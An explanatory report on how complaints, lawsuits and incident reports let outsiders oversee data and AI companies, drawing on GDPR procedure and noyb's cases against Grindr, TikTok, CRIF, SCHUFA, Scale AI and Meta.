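# Complaints, lawsuits and incident reports as ways of overseeing AI companies

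## How do complaints, lawsuits and incident reports work as oversight?

In 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council and noyb, an Austrian non-profit that brings privacy cases, complained to Norway's data protection authority about the dating app Grindr and the advertising companies that received its users' personal data. One of those companies was Xandr, which Microsoft now owns. In October 2026 the authority fined Xandr 92 million Norwegian kroner, about €8.5 million, as Kaldestad reported in *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros* (2026).

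Much oversight of technology companies starts like this, with someone outside the company, because the regulator cannot see inside it. Grindr's users could not see their data leaving the app either. The complaint relied on technical tests by a security company, mnemonic, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *€ 5,8 million fine for Grindr*. Regulators can demand records, and under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, in force since May 2018, a company that refuses access risks the highest class of fine. But the regulator has to know which company to ask, and what to ask for. This is, if anything, harder with AI companies, because the training data, users' conversations and internal test results are mostly on computers that the developer controls.

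Outsiders can supply some of that knowledge through complaints, lawsuits and incident reports. A complaint is a request by an affected person, or a group acting for them, that a regulator investigate and decide on an alleged breach of the law. In a lawsuit, they take the claim to a court instead. An incident report is an account of harm or near-harm from an AI system, sent to a regulator, a database or the developer so that others can learn from it or act on it. Strategic litigation means lawsuits or complaints chosen for their effect on the law or an industry as well as for the claimant.

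### Police patrols and fire alarms

The usual terms for this kind of oversight come from political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress look for misbehaviour themselves, while in "fire alarm" oversight they wait for a concerned group to complain to them.

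*Abdication or Delegation?*, a later paper by McCubbins, restated why politicians would prefer alarms to patrols. Politicians who rely on alarms spend little time searching for problems. A complaint also shows that some voter cares about the problem, and the politician who fixes it can take the credit, whereas a patrol may find trouble that no constituent cares about. McCubbins also thought alarms were more effective, because they bring penalties and rewards aimed at particular conduct.

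Complaints can save a regulator the work of searching for problems at companies, just as they save Congress the work of searching for problems at agencies. Other people still have to do that work. In the Grindr case, mnemonic did the testing, the researcher Wolfie Christl of Cracked Labs helped to study the advertising industry, and noyb helped to draft the complaints. The electoral part of the argument applies less well to regulators, because a politician loses little by missing a problem that no voter has noticed, while a regulator whose job is to protect people's data has failed at that job if it misses one, whether or not anyone complains.

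Alarms also depend on someone noticing the harm, being able to prove it, and getting a hearing. People who never learn that a company profiled or misdescribed them will not complain. People who suspect it may be unable to prove it, because the company holds the evidence, and an understaffed regulator can leave even a well-documented complaint unaddressed. The gap between the problems that occur and those that anyone reports is called under-reporting. Because of it, a lack of reports can mean either that problems are rare or that people haven't noticed them.

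Reports can also be false alarms. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, pointed out that people who raise alarms have a stake in the outcome, so an overseer cannot simply believe them. Drawing on a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins, she argued that a report can be more credible if the reporter went to some expense, would suffer for lying, or is known to share the overseer's aims. An organisation that brings cases every year has a reputation to lose, while a one-off complainant has much less at stake, and filling in a web form takes almost no time or money. By this reasoning, a channel that makes reporting easy will collect more reports but give the overseer less reason to believe each one. Its precision, meaning the share of reports that turn out to concern a real problem within its remit, may well fall. The channel then depends on triage, which means sorting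 reports by how urgently and how fully each needs examining.

### A GDPR complaint, step by step

Suppose a woman in Vienna believes that an AI company with its European headquarters in Dublin is using her personal data unlawfully. Her first step will often be an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles her to a copy of the data the company holds on her and an account of how it is used. She could complain without making a request, but the company's answer or refusal gives her evidence. Many complaints are about access requests themselves. These made up 42% of the complaints that Ireland's data protection authority received in 2025, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

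Article 77 of the GDPR, reproduced in *Chapter VIII* by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), lets a person complain to the authority where they live, where they work or where the breach took place. Someone who lives in Vienna can file there, and the authority must tell them about the complaint's progress and outcome. Under Article 80, they can authorise a non-profit active in data protection to complain, appeal or sue on their behalf. Member states may also let such a body act without an individual client.

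Because the company has its main EU establishment in Ireland, the Irish authority becomes the lead authority. It investigates and writes a draft decision, while the Austrian authority remains the woman's point of contact. The European Data Protection Board's *Article 65 FAQ* (2021) describes the next steps. The lead authority consults the other authorities concerned on the draft, and they have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection. If nobody objects, the lead authority can adopt the draft. If it accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the Board, where the national authorities decide together.

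The Board's ruling under Article 65 binds the authorities in the dispute. The Board has one month, or two in a complex case, to reach a ruling by a two-thirds majority. If it doesn't, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie. The Irish authority must then issue a final decision to the company, based on the ruling, within a month of being notified.

All of these deadlines fall late in the process. For the investigation itself, Article 60 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires only that the lead authority submit its draft "without delay". A newer regulation will set binding deadlines for investigations that authorities open after 2 April 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. Cross-border procedure does not explain all of the delay.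 The Xandr case took six years, even though the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) lists it as a national case.

Few disputes reach the Board. It adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it sees as a sign of growing consensus among the authorities, the legal news site Mondaq reports. Disputes that do reach it can take years to resolve. After noyb complained about Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2018, the Board ruled that the Irish authority should also have investigated the company's use of sensitive data. The Irish authority sued the Board for overreach and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025, as noyb recounts in *Annual Report 2025 out now!* (2026). That ruling came more than six years after the complaint and settled only that this part of the investigation must take place.

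The woman in Vienna can also take an authority to court. Article 78 lets her challenge a binding decision that concerns her, or sue if the authority does not handle her complaint or tells her nothing about it for three months. The three-month limit applies only to updating her on the complaint, not to deciding it. She must sue in the authority's own country, so where she sues depends on which authority issues the decision. Under Article 60, when the authorities agree to dismiss a complaint, the one that received it issues the dismissal, so she can contest it in Austria. If the Irish authority upholds her complaint but does too little about it, she has to go to an Irish court.

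Article 79 also lets her sue the company directly, without going through a regulator, either in a country where it has an establishment or in her own. Article 82 entitles her to compensation for damage. Direct suits usually cost more than complaints but avoid the cross-border procedure, as noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) explains. But they can take years. Max Schrems, who runs noyb, sued Meta in 2014, and in December 2025 Austria's Supreme Court ruled that the company must disclose all the personal data it has on its users. By then the case had come before that court three times and the European Court of Justice twice. An approved non-profit can also bring a collective action, which is one case on behalf of many people. noyb has that approval in Austria and Ireland and began preparing its first such case in 2025.

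### A lawsuit in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, and outsiders there rely more on the courts. The claimant files a document, also called a complaint, that sets out the alleged facts and the laws the company has allegedly broken. The company usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a valid legal claim. If they would not, the suit can end before anyone has examined the evidence.

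If a lawsuit isn't dismissed, it moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and data, and witnesses answer questions under oath. The case then goes to trial or, far more often, the parties settle.

Discovery is the part of a lawsuit that matters most for oversight, because it lets the claimant's own lawyers read the company's internal records. In a GDPR complaint, it is the authority that can search those records. The public might not see what the lawyers read, since a judge can seal documents. A settlement can also end the case with no finding about who was right.

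### Incident reports

People can file incident reports without seeking a verdict. For example, a nurse might report that a chatbot suggested a dangerous dose, which a colleague caught in time. The nurse may have no legal claim against anyone, but the developer can use the report to fix the fault, and other hospitals can watch for it. The nurse may not be entitled to a decision or an appeal, or perhaps even a reply.

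*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that incident reporting helps regulators learn about harms that have already happened and sources of risk that nobody anticipated. It describes one arrangement in which reporting is compulsory for the developers of AI models and voluntary for those who use them downstream. It also says that reporting works well when regulators and industry both want to reduce a risk and agencies have the staff to read the reports. Reporting is therefore less useful where their interests differ. A company may welcome a report of an embarrassing fault but be much less glad to hear that its main source of training data is unlawful. An outsider making the second kind of complaint probably needs a procedure that ends in an order.

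The EU's AI Act provides for both allegations of a breach and warnings about risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists the outside sources that the Act's enforcers can use: alerts from a scientific panel about EU-wide risks, reports from whistleblowers, citizens' complaints to national market surveillance authorities, and complaints to the EU's AI Office alleging breaches of the Act, made by firms that build on another company's general-purpose model.

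### Exposure, binding decisions and changed conduct

A complaint or lawsuit can expose a company's practice, lead to a binding decision from a regulator or court, and change what the company does. These results can come years apart and in an unexpected order.

In the Grindr case, the tests and complaints came first, and a change in conduct soon followed. Fortune (2021) reported that Grindr's new owners introduced a new consent system in April 2020, a few months after the complaints. The binding decision took far longer to secure. The Borgarting Court of Appeal dismissed Grindr's appeal against its fine on 21 October 2025, according to PPC Land, more than five years after the unlawful sharing ended on 7 April 2020. The complaints may have prompted the new consent system, but the app was also changing hands around then, and the new owners may have had their own reasons for the change.

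Total fines are a nearly useless guide to how much complaints and lawsuits bring to light, although people often use them as shorthand for success. A practice can come to light without any fine, and the total does not show who uncovered it. noyb's figure of €2 billion for fines from its own legal work has the same limits, and noyb adds that many of those fines remain uncollected because appeals are pending.

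The total value of fines is not much better as a count of binding decisions, because a few very large cases dominate it. Authorities across Europe imposed about €1.146 billion in fines in 2025. Ireland accounted for €531 million of that, or 46%, almost all of it from a single decision against TikTok, PPC Land (2026) reports. The law contributes to this imbalance because Article 83 caps fines for the most serious breaches at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so larger companies can face larger fines for the same offence. Some fines may also be reduced or overturned on appeal; Chen noted in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* (2026) that Xandr had three weeks to challenge its own. The total also leaves out judgments such as the Austrian one on access to Meta's data, which may matter to millions of users.

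The total value of fines is most misleading as a measure of whether companies changed their conduct. A company can pay a fine and continue the practice, or it can stop years before the fine becomes final, as Grindr did. Fines can still be useful. noyb cites its own study, which found them among the most effective tools authorities have, and they may deter companies that never appear in a case. But finding out whether a practice has stopped requires checking the practice itself. Article 60 of the GDPR requires a company to tell the lead authority what it has done to comply, and requires the lead authority to inform the other authorities concerned. It does not require anyone to tell the complainant, who may have to test the product again to find out.

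## How do complainants uncover what companies do with personal data?

Outsiders can find out what a company does with personal data by testing its product, asking the company, or pooling the answers that many people receive. Each method misses things that another can reveal, so complainants often combine them.

### Asking the company

An access request is free and needs no lawyer, and under Article 12 of the GDPR the company normally has a month to answer. In 2011 Max Schrems, then a law student, asked Facebook for his data under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Facebook sent him a file of more than 1,200 pages. It included messages and other items he had deleted, which no longer appeared in his view of the site, so users could not have known that Facebook kept them. Schrems used the file in a series of complaints to the Irish data protection authority, which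 then audited the company.

The answer to an access request is good evidence because it comes from the company. Facebook, for example, could hardly deny that it had kept deleted messages, though it could still argue that it was allowed to.

Companies don't always give a full answer the first time. On 20 August 2024 a TikTok user downloaded his data with the tool in the app, according to PPC Land's *Your dating app activity is TikTok's business now*. One file, labelled "Off TikTok Activity", referred to things he had done outside TikTok but didn't explain them. According to noyb's *TikTok unlawfully tracks your shopping habits* (2025), he kept asking, and TikTok admitted that the tool holds only the data the company considers most "relevant". It eventually disclosed that it knew which other apps he used, including Grindr, and what he did in them, such as putting a product in a shopping cart.

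Using a gay dating app can indicate a person's sexual orientation, and Article 9 of the GDPR allows companies to process that kind of data only in exceptional cases. In December 2025 noyb filed two complaints with the Austrian authority. In one, noyb says TikTok's answer still did not explain what data the company processes and why. In the other, it accuses TikTok, Grindr and AppsFlyer, an Israeli company that tracks activity in apps, of sharing and using the data unlawfully. Republic World (2025) reported that none of the three companies was immediately available for comment.

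TikTok's answer showed that it had the data, but not how it got the data. AppsFlyer's role is an inference, and noyb says only that the data "likely" came that way. Grindr's data sharing was already known. In January 2020, a complaint by the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2020) quoted a 2018 Grindr privacy policy that listed device identifiers, distance information and part of the user's profile among the data Grindr gave advertising companies. The TikTok user discovered a recipient he had not known about and saw an example of what that recipient could learn about him.

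### Pooling the answers

One person's file cannot show how a company treats people in general. noyb tried to overcome this limit in the case of CRIF, an Austrian credit agency. Banks, phone companies and online shops buy CRIF's scores to help decide whether to accept a customer. People often don't know the score exists, so someone who can't get a phone contract may never learn why.

noyb invited people to request their data from CRIF and share the answers, and 2,440 did. *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (noyb, 2025) describes the first analysis of these files, which contained more than 40,000 queries about these people and over 28,000 scores on a scale from 250 to 700. Women averaged 547 points and men 522. The average was 523 in Vienna, 519 in Graz and 513 in Linz, compared with 530 in the rest of Austria. Scores rose by about 2.6 points per year of age, so a 30-year age gap corresponds to 78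 points, about three times the gap between men and women. CRIF had payment records, mostly debt collection claims, for only around 10% of people.

The analysis is less clear about which factor matters most. It says that age appears to have the greatest influence, but a few lines later it quotes Schrems as saying that address dominates and that age and gender play only a minor part. The city averages can't settle this, because they hide differences between neighbourhoods. News.at's *Datenschützer von Noyb klagen Kreditauskunftei CRIF* (2026) reported that Schrems also cited one person whose score rose by 150 points after a move from Vienna to Carinthia. Older and younger people may live in different places, so separating the factors would require a model that estimates their effects together. The participants were also volunteers, and people who had been refused a contract may have been keener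 to join.

CRIF disputes what its scores mean more than how it calculates them. Its data protection expert, Ingrid Francisco, told reporters that people without negative records always get a positive, middling score and can take part in economic life unhindered. She said women score better because, statistically, they pay more reliably. Other inputs, she said, include frequent moves and the number of email addresses and phone numbers a person has. She added that CRIF uses data from address companies only to identify people, not to calculate scores.

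It is still unclear whether the scores predict anything, which is the more important question. noyb has been working with a professor of financial mathematics to compare the 28,000 scores with participants' actual finances. In September 2025 it expected results within weeks, and noyb's *CRIF case shows* (2026) called the evaluation "almost complete" in January. When noyb sued CRIF in June 2026, it argued that for 90% of people the score rests on age, gender and address. Its announcement gave no figures from the comparison, and noyb does not appear to have published them since. Until it does, the claim that the scores are a poor measure of creditworthiness is plausible but unproven. Scores based on age and address could predict missed payments quite well on average and still be unfair to many individuals.

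The pooled files were more conclusive about where the data came from. They listed T-Mobile, Drei, Allianz and Klarna, among others, as sources that CRIF used to verify people's details. These companies had told noyb that they only retrieved data from CRIF and supplied none. noyb thought they might not have known that they were supplying it. A letter from CRIF to its business customers suggests that they could have read about the arrangement. In it, CRIF offers them a privacy notice under which it processes the data they send "for its own purposes".

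noyb then sent access requests on the participants' behalf to the three address companies that supply most of CRIF's addresses. Two of them, Compass-Verlag and DPIT, named public registers such as the commercial register and the trade register. AZ Direct, the largest supplier, named no specific source for almost any of the participants, although it had sold CRIF more than 7 million records. A single non-answer might have been an oversight. Some 2,400 of them look like a company that did not keep track, or did not want to say.

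noyb had complained about AZ Direct's sales to CRIF in March 2021, so that trade was already known by 2025. The pooled files showed its scale, its other participants and the pattern of the scores. The Austrian Supreme Court has since ruled that credit agencies may not collect data from address companies that process it for marketing. Robert Haupt, a Viennese lawyer, brought the cases behind those rulings independently of noyb, as noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) acknowledges.

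### When the copy leaves something out

Pooling answers doesn't help if the company leaves the same data out of every one. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, holds data on about 69 million people. On 15 July 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also kept an archive of old loans, insolvencies, wage garnishments and debts that people had often settled years before. Even specialists hardly knew about the archive, according to taz's *Medienbericht über Schatten-Datenbank* (2026).

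Access requests had not revealed the archive because SCHUFA left it out of the copies it sent. It argued that consumers mainly want to know which data affect their current score. PPC Land's *SCHUFA faces injunction over shadow database on 69 million consumers* (2026) reports noyb's estimate that about 1.6 million people a year received incomplete copies. Someone who had paid off a debt and later asked for a copy would have found no trace of the debt and reasonably concluded that SCHUFA had deleted the record. Lawsuits had not revealed the archive either. The lawyer Raphael Rohrmoser said that people had brought countless cases against SCHUFA over access and erasure, and he now questions whether the information it gave in them was always accurate.

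SCHUFA first mentioned the historical data publicly a few days before the reports appeared, after the journalists had sent it questions. The journalists also wrote to dozens of companies that might have used the archive. Only a bank, a payment service and an energy supplier confirmed that they had.

Since spring 2025, the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse, which supervises SCHUFA, had been examining the tests that SCHUFA runs on the old data, but the journalists were the first to tell the public about the data. noyb acted later, sending SCHUFA a formal warning on 26 August 2026. Its *‘Shadow database’ scandal* (2026) credits the two newsrooms with the discovery. SCHUFA rejected noyb's demands, and noyb (2026) announced in September that it would sue.

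SCHUFA says that the archive is separate from its live data, does not affect anyone's current score and keeps records for ten years at most. It uses the records to work out what score a new formula would have given someone on a past date, so that a bank can check whether the formula would have predicted later defaults. banking.vision's *The SCHUFA shadow database* (2026), a post by a consultant to banks, defends this use because supervisors generally expect banks to test a rating method on at least five years of data, and only SCHUFA has that history. But the consultant is not convinced by SCHUFA's reason for leaving the archive out of the copies people receive when they request their data. That objection seems right, because even if testing formulas justifies keeping the records, it does not explain hiding them from the person concerned.

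### Measuring what the software sends

Technical measurement can show where personal data goes without relying on the company's answer. Websites and apps often contain code from other companies, which sends messages over the internet. A researcher can record these messages on their own device, see who receives them and often read what they contain.

Researchers used this kind of measurement against Scale AI, a US company that supplies training data to AI developers. Its platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, whose tasks include writing prompts and ranking chatbots' answers. On 27 October 2026, noyb and three partners filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). One partner was DiPLab, a Paris-based research group that studies platform work.

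Noyb's five complaints against Scale AI allege that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying a work session from start to finish, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which cites Reuters. The trackers allegedly included pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, which are snippets of code that tell an advertising platform what a visitor does on a page (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). The complainants also say that Scale left data requests unanswered, so measuring the tracking directly may have been the only way to uncover it.

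Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It says that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so the authorities may have to decide how free contributors are to refuse when refusing means losing the work. Scale has no base in the EU, so there is no lead authority to take over the complaints, and the authorities may reach different answers.

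An organisation can also learn from measurement how software it chose handles personal data. In June 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a pupil whose school used Microsoft 365 Education, Microsoft's office software for schools. Microsoft had referred questions about the pupil's data to the school, which knew little about what Microsoft collected. The software had also placed tracking cookies on the pupil's device. These small files let a website recognise the same browser again, and Microsoft's documentation linked them to advertising and the analysis of users' behaviour.

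The authority found in October 2025 that Microsoft had not answered the access request properly, and in January 2026 that it had set tracking cookies without consent. The school and Austria's education ministry told the authority that they had not known about the cookies before the complaint, though anyone with the right tools could have seen them on a pupil's laptop. Nobody seems to have checked. Microsoft had assumed that schools would be responsible for the data, and the schools had assumed that Microsoft's product was lawful.

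Researchers can't measure what happens to data on someone else's server. They can see that a keystroke log leaves a laptop, but not who later watches the replay or how long the company keeps the log. An access request can help at that point, because the company has to account for the data it received. The TikTok user's request helped in this way with the data from Grindr, and measurements of the Grindr app might now show whether the data did pass through AppsFlyer.

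### Who found it first?

noyb's announcements can make every complaint look like a discovery. Some of them were. The requests to Facebook and TikTok gave the requesters facts that they could not have seen for themselves, and the Microsoft complaint told a ministry something it did not know about software in its own schools. With CRIF, the access requests filled in a practice that noyb had already been fighting for four years. DiPLab's research on Outlier was part of the complaints from the start, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two revealed the tracking. With SCHUFA, the complainants plainly followed the journalists, as European groups also did with the face-search company Clearview AI, which *The New York Times* had exposed in January 2020.

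Insiders can reveal things that none of these methods would. In 2020 Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who later worked on the Outlier research, told European regulators what he had heard as a contractor transcribing recordings from Apple's voice assistant, Siri. A user could have detected that a recording left the phone, but not that a person was listening to it.

Complainants also sometimes expose practices that companies had already disclosed, or say they had. Grindr's privacy policy mentioned advertising companies, Microsoft's documentation described its cookies, and Scale says that it told its contributors about the tracking. In each case the complainants showed how a general statement that few people read applied to a specific person. This is useful to a regulator, who needs to know what happened and to whom, but it reveals less that is new than finding an archive that even specialists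 had not heard of.

These cases cannot show how often access requests expose anything, because people rarely publicise a request that turned up nothing, and noyb chooses which of its findings to announce. A fair test would count all the requests made in some period, but nobody seems to have done this.

### What access requests cannot reach

Article 15 covers personal data, and much of what an outsider might want to know about a company isn't personal data. In April 2021 a man in Austria asked a credit agency what data it held on him, and later argued that this should include the statistics behind his score. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled against him in June 2026 (PPC Land, *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, 2026). The score is personal data because it is a judgement about him, but general statistics that feed into it are not, because they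 may be the same for many people and describe no one in particular.

The court did not decide whether he could obtain the statistics another way. Article 15 also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a company cannot refuse to provide this just by calling the logic a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. So a person may be able to learn why an algorithm rejected them, but probably not whether it rejects too many people like them. The CRIF project came closer to answering that second question by collecting thousands of scores, which was possible only because each participant had a score to request.

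Personal data is even harder to uncover in AI models. A chatbot user can request their conversations and account details, and perhaps any training documents about them that the developer can find. But a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are not organized as records about named people. Each document may slightly alter many of them. Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether weights contain personal data. Hamburg's argued in 2024 that a language model's weights do not, while the European Data Protection Board said later that year that it depends on the model. Even if weights do contain personal data, Article 15 would entitle a person only to their own data, not to the model or the developer's safety tests. A claimant in the United States might obtain those tests through discovery.

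The method also depends on people asking for their data. Few do, and the European Commission has proposed letting companies refuse more requests. By noyb's figure, about 2% of the people SCHUFA has on file receive copies in a year. CRIF told reporters that it has 9.7 million records, some of them duplicates, so the 2,440 participants are roughly one for every 4,000 records. Their data was enough to show that men score lower than women on average, but would probably not reveal a fault that affects a few hundred people.

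## What have noyb's complaints achieved?

With about twenty staff, noyb cannot pursue every breach it hears about. It prefers cases that affect many people, are likely to succeed and justify their cost, so it tends to target the largest companies and industry-wide practices. noyb's *How we work* warns that a lost case can set back data protection generally, presumably because other companies can then point to the result. To decide where to file, noyb compares authorities and courts on fees, speed and expertise, and it chooses the complainant and timing accordingly.

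noyb divides its cases into two main kinds. Its standard-setting cases concern points of law that are still in dispute, and they aim for a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice or the European Data Protection Board that will apply across the EU. Its enforcement actions concern companies that ignore clear law. They aim to make national authorities apply it, often through near-identical complaints in many countries.

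A standard-setting case can be worthwhile even if the company involved never changes, because the ruling affects everyone else. An enforcement action is meant to stop a practice, so it fails if the practice continues. Because noyb selects cases it expects to win, its results are a poor guide to how an ordinary person's complaint would fare.

### What the totals measure

On 27 October 2026, noyb's website listed 890 cases, of which 408 (46%) were pending. The number pending was down from 460 at the end of 2025, according to noyb's annual report, so cases have been closing faster than noyb opens them. Closed cases include complaints that authorities dismissed and others that noyb withdrew because the company had complied, so not all of them are wins.

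Most of the 890 cases probably come from two campaigns, one about data transfers to the United States and one about cookie banners, which together produced around 800 complaints. The share of cases still pending therefore mostly reflects how authorities handled those two campaigns. noyb notes that the database behind the count leaves out civil lawsuits, so Schrems's eleven-year case against Meta over access to his data is probably not in it.

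The figure of €2 billion in fines depends on even fewer cases. The list noyb publishes has 13 entries totalling about €2.04 billion. Meta's €1.2 billion fine over data transfers makes up 59% of that. Adding a €395 million set of fines against Meta and a €325 million fine against Google brings the share to 94%. The other ten entries come to about €123 million. If Meta won its appeal against the largest fine, the total would fall by more than half.

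noyb credits its own work with every fine that followed a complaint it helped to bring. Often it had partners. The Norwegian Consumer Council worked with it on Grindr and Xandr, and Privacy International, a British group, on a complaint about the advertising company Criteo. Regulators also widen cases. The Criteo complaint concerned how people could withdraw consent, but France's data protection authority, the CNIL, went on to find failures of transparency, access and erasure as well. Part of Criteo's €40 million fine therefore punished breaches that nobody had complained about. noyb can fairly say that its complaint started the investigation, but the CNIL did much of the finding.

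noyb spent less than €1.3 million in 2025, which makes €2 billion look like an astonishing return. But the fines go to the states that impose them, and public authorities pay for most of the investigations.

### Schrems I and II

The largest fine on the list began with a complaint that Schrems made before noyb existed. EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The European Commission can declare a country's protection adequate, and companies can then send data there freely. In 2000 it did this for US companies that joined a scheme called Safe Harbour.

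In June 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance, Schrems complained to the Irish authority that Facebook was sending his data to the US, where intelligence agencies could access it. The authority refused to investigate because the Commission had already approved Safe Harbour. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. In October 2015 that court struck down the Commission's decision approving Safe Harbour, in the ruling known as Schrems I.

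The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. Facebook also relied on standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient of the data promises to protect it to EU standards. In July 2020, in Schrems II, the Court struck down Privacy Shield because US surveillance was too broad and Europeans had no adequate way to challenge it in court. It upheld the contractual clauses, but required authorities to stop transfers where a contract could not protect the data in practice.

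The Irish authority ruled against Meta in May 2023, ten years after the complaint. It had not proposed a fine, but the European Data Protection Board required one, and the authority set it at €1.2 billion. It also gave Meta about five months to suspend the transfers. Before that deadline, the Commission approved a third scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so Meta could continue the transfers. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the scheme as of November 2026.

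The transfers continued, but in response to Schrems II the US government created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb objects that this "court" is part of the executive and rests on an order that a president can change at any time. The EU's General Court, however, upheld the third scheme on 3 September 2025, as Wery reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (2025). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought that case, has appealed.

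Europeans had filed only two complaints under the new scheme by March 2026 (Newman, 2026, *EU citizens file two complaints under EU-US Data Privacy Framework*). The low number could mean that the safeguards work, but it is weak evidence either way, because people can rarely tell whether an intelligence agency has read their data.

The scheme may still be struck down. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces companies' promises under the scheme. noyb argues that the agency therefore no longer has the independence that EU law requires, and Schrems has been preparing another challenge. Duball reports that EU and US officials told a conference that the scheme remains sound.

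The two Schrems rulings were extremely far-reaching as standard-setting cases, since each removed the legal basis that thousands of companies were using. Their effect on people's privacy is much harder to see. In *Explaining the Success of Litigation Strategies in the Schrems Cases*, Terpan and Saurugger define success narrowly, as getting the Commission's decisions struck down, and caution that winning in court may not bring better protection.

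Terpan and Saurugger also doubt that the victories can be credited to one determined activist alone. They found at least 71 organisations that publicly supported Schrems, and two groups with legal expertise, Digital Rights Ireland and the US-based EPIC, took part in the proceedings. But they examine two wins and no comparable defeats, so they cannot show how much this support mattered. One such defeat came in 2017, when the General Court dismissed Digital Rights Ireland's direct challenge to Privacy Shield because the group had no standing to bring it. Schrems got the same scheme struck down by starting with a complaint to a regulator, which suggests that the choice of route mattered at least as much as the number of allies.

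Fahey (2025), in *Strategic litigation and EU law on cross-border data transfers*, points out that Schrems has taken few cases to the EU's highest court, and noyb fewer still. She argues that most of their work with EU law happens outside courtrooms, so studies of judgments will miss it. noyb's two mass campaigns are the best place to look for its effects.

### One complaint, 101 times

On 18 August 2020, a month after Schrems II, noyb filed complaints against 101 European companies. It had searched major websites in each country for code from Google Analytics, which measures how people use a site, and Facebook Connect, which links a site to Facebook. Both sent every visitor's data to the United States, and neither was essential to running the sites, as noyb explained in EPIC's *Schrems Files 101 Complaints Targeting US-EU Data Transfers* (2020).

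The complaints were close to a natural experiment. Their facts were similar and the Court had just clarified the law, so differences in the results mostly reflect differences between the authorities. According to noyb's *101 complaints overview*, 73 complaints were still pending after three years. noyb had won nine, partly won three, lost one and withdrawn five. Authorities had closed the other ten without a ruling.

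Authorities had decided 13 cases, and noyb won at least partly in 12 of them, but those 12 were only 12% of the complaints it had filed. Sweden's authority had closed all six of its complaints, while Ireland's, which supervises Google and Meta, had closed none of its six. Twenty of 32 authorities had not decided a single complaint, according to noyb's *23 years of illegal data transfers due to inactive DPAs* (2023). The first decision, in Austria, took almost a year and a half. Only Sweden imposed fines, of €1 million on the telecoms company Tele2 and about €25,000 on the online retailer CDON.

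Roughly a dozen websites dropped the tool before any decision, about as many as there were rulings in noyb's favour. Authorities mostly closed the ten complaints without a ruling because the site had stopped using the tool, and noyb withdrew three of its five because the company had complied. Other sites may have dropped it while their cases were pending, but nobody seems to have checked.

noyb does not appear to have published a later tally. The new transfer scheme of July 2023 gave authorities a reason to leave the remaining complaints alone, because companies now had a legal basis for sending data to US firms that joined. It did nothing to legalise what they had sent before.

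### Cookie banners

In its second mass campaign, noyb warned companies before filing complaints. It wrote software that scanned websites for unlawful cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking. Many banners had no "reject" button or hid the option to refuse behind several clicks. The software generated a draft complaint, which noyb's lawyers checked and sent to the company with instructions for fixing the banner.

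noyb sent its first warnings to 516 websites on 31 May 2021. Companies fixed 42% of the violations within 30 days, noyb (2021) reported, but only 94 sites fixed everything, and noyb filed complaints against the other 422. In a later round, companies fixed only 24% of the violations, despite having 60 days, according to noyb's *Final round of “One Trust” cookie banners*. noyb thought the companies most willing to change had already done so.

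The best evidence comes from noyb's *Where did all the “reject” buttons come from?!* (2022), which compares scans of the same 1,631 websites in March 2021 and October 2022. Between the scans, 56% of the sites improved their banners. Of the 1,377 that had offered no "reject" button, 574 added one. noyb had warned 483 of the sites. Of the 1,148 it had not contacted, 543 (47%) also improved. If noyb used the same measure of improvement throughout, about 77% of the warned sites improved, which is about 30 percentage points more than among the sites it had not contacted.

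That difference is only a rough measure of what a warning achieves. noyb chose to warn the most visited sites, and large sites may have been quicker to change even without a warning. The sites it did not contact were also an imperfect control group, because the campaign reached them in other ways. OneTrust, whose software produced all these banners, responded to the complaints by alerting its customers and changing its default settings. That may have done more than any single complaint, since it affected thousands of websites. The 30 points could therefore understate noyb's influence.

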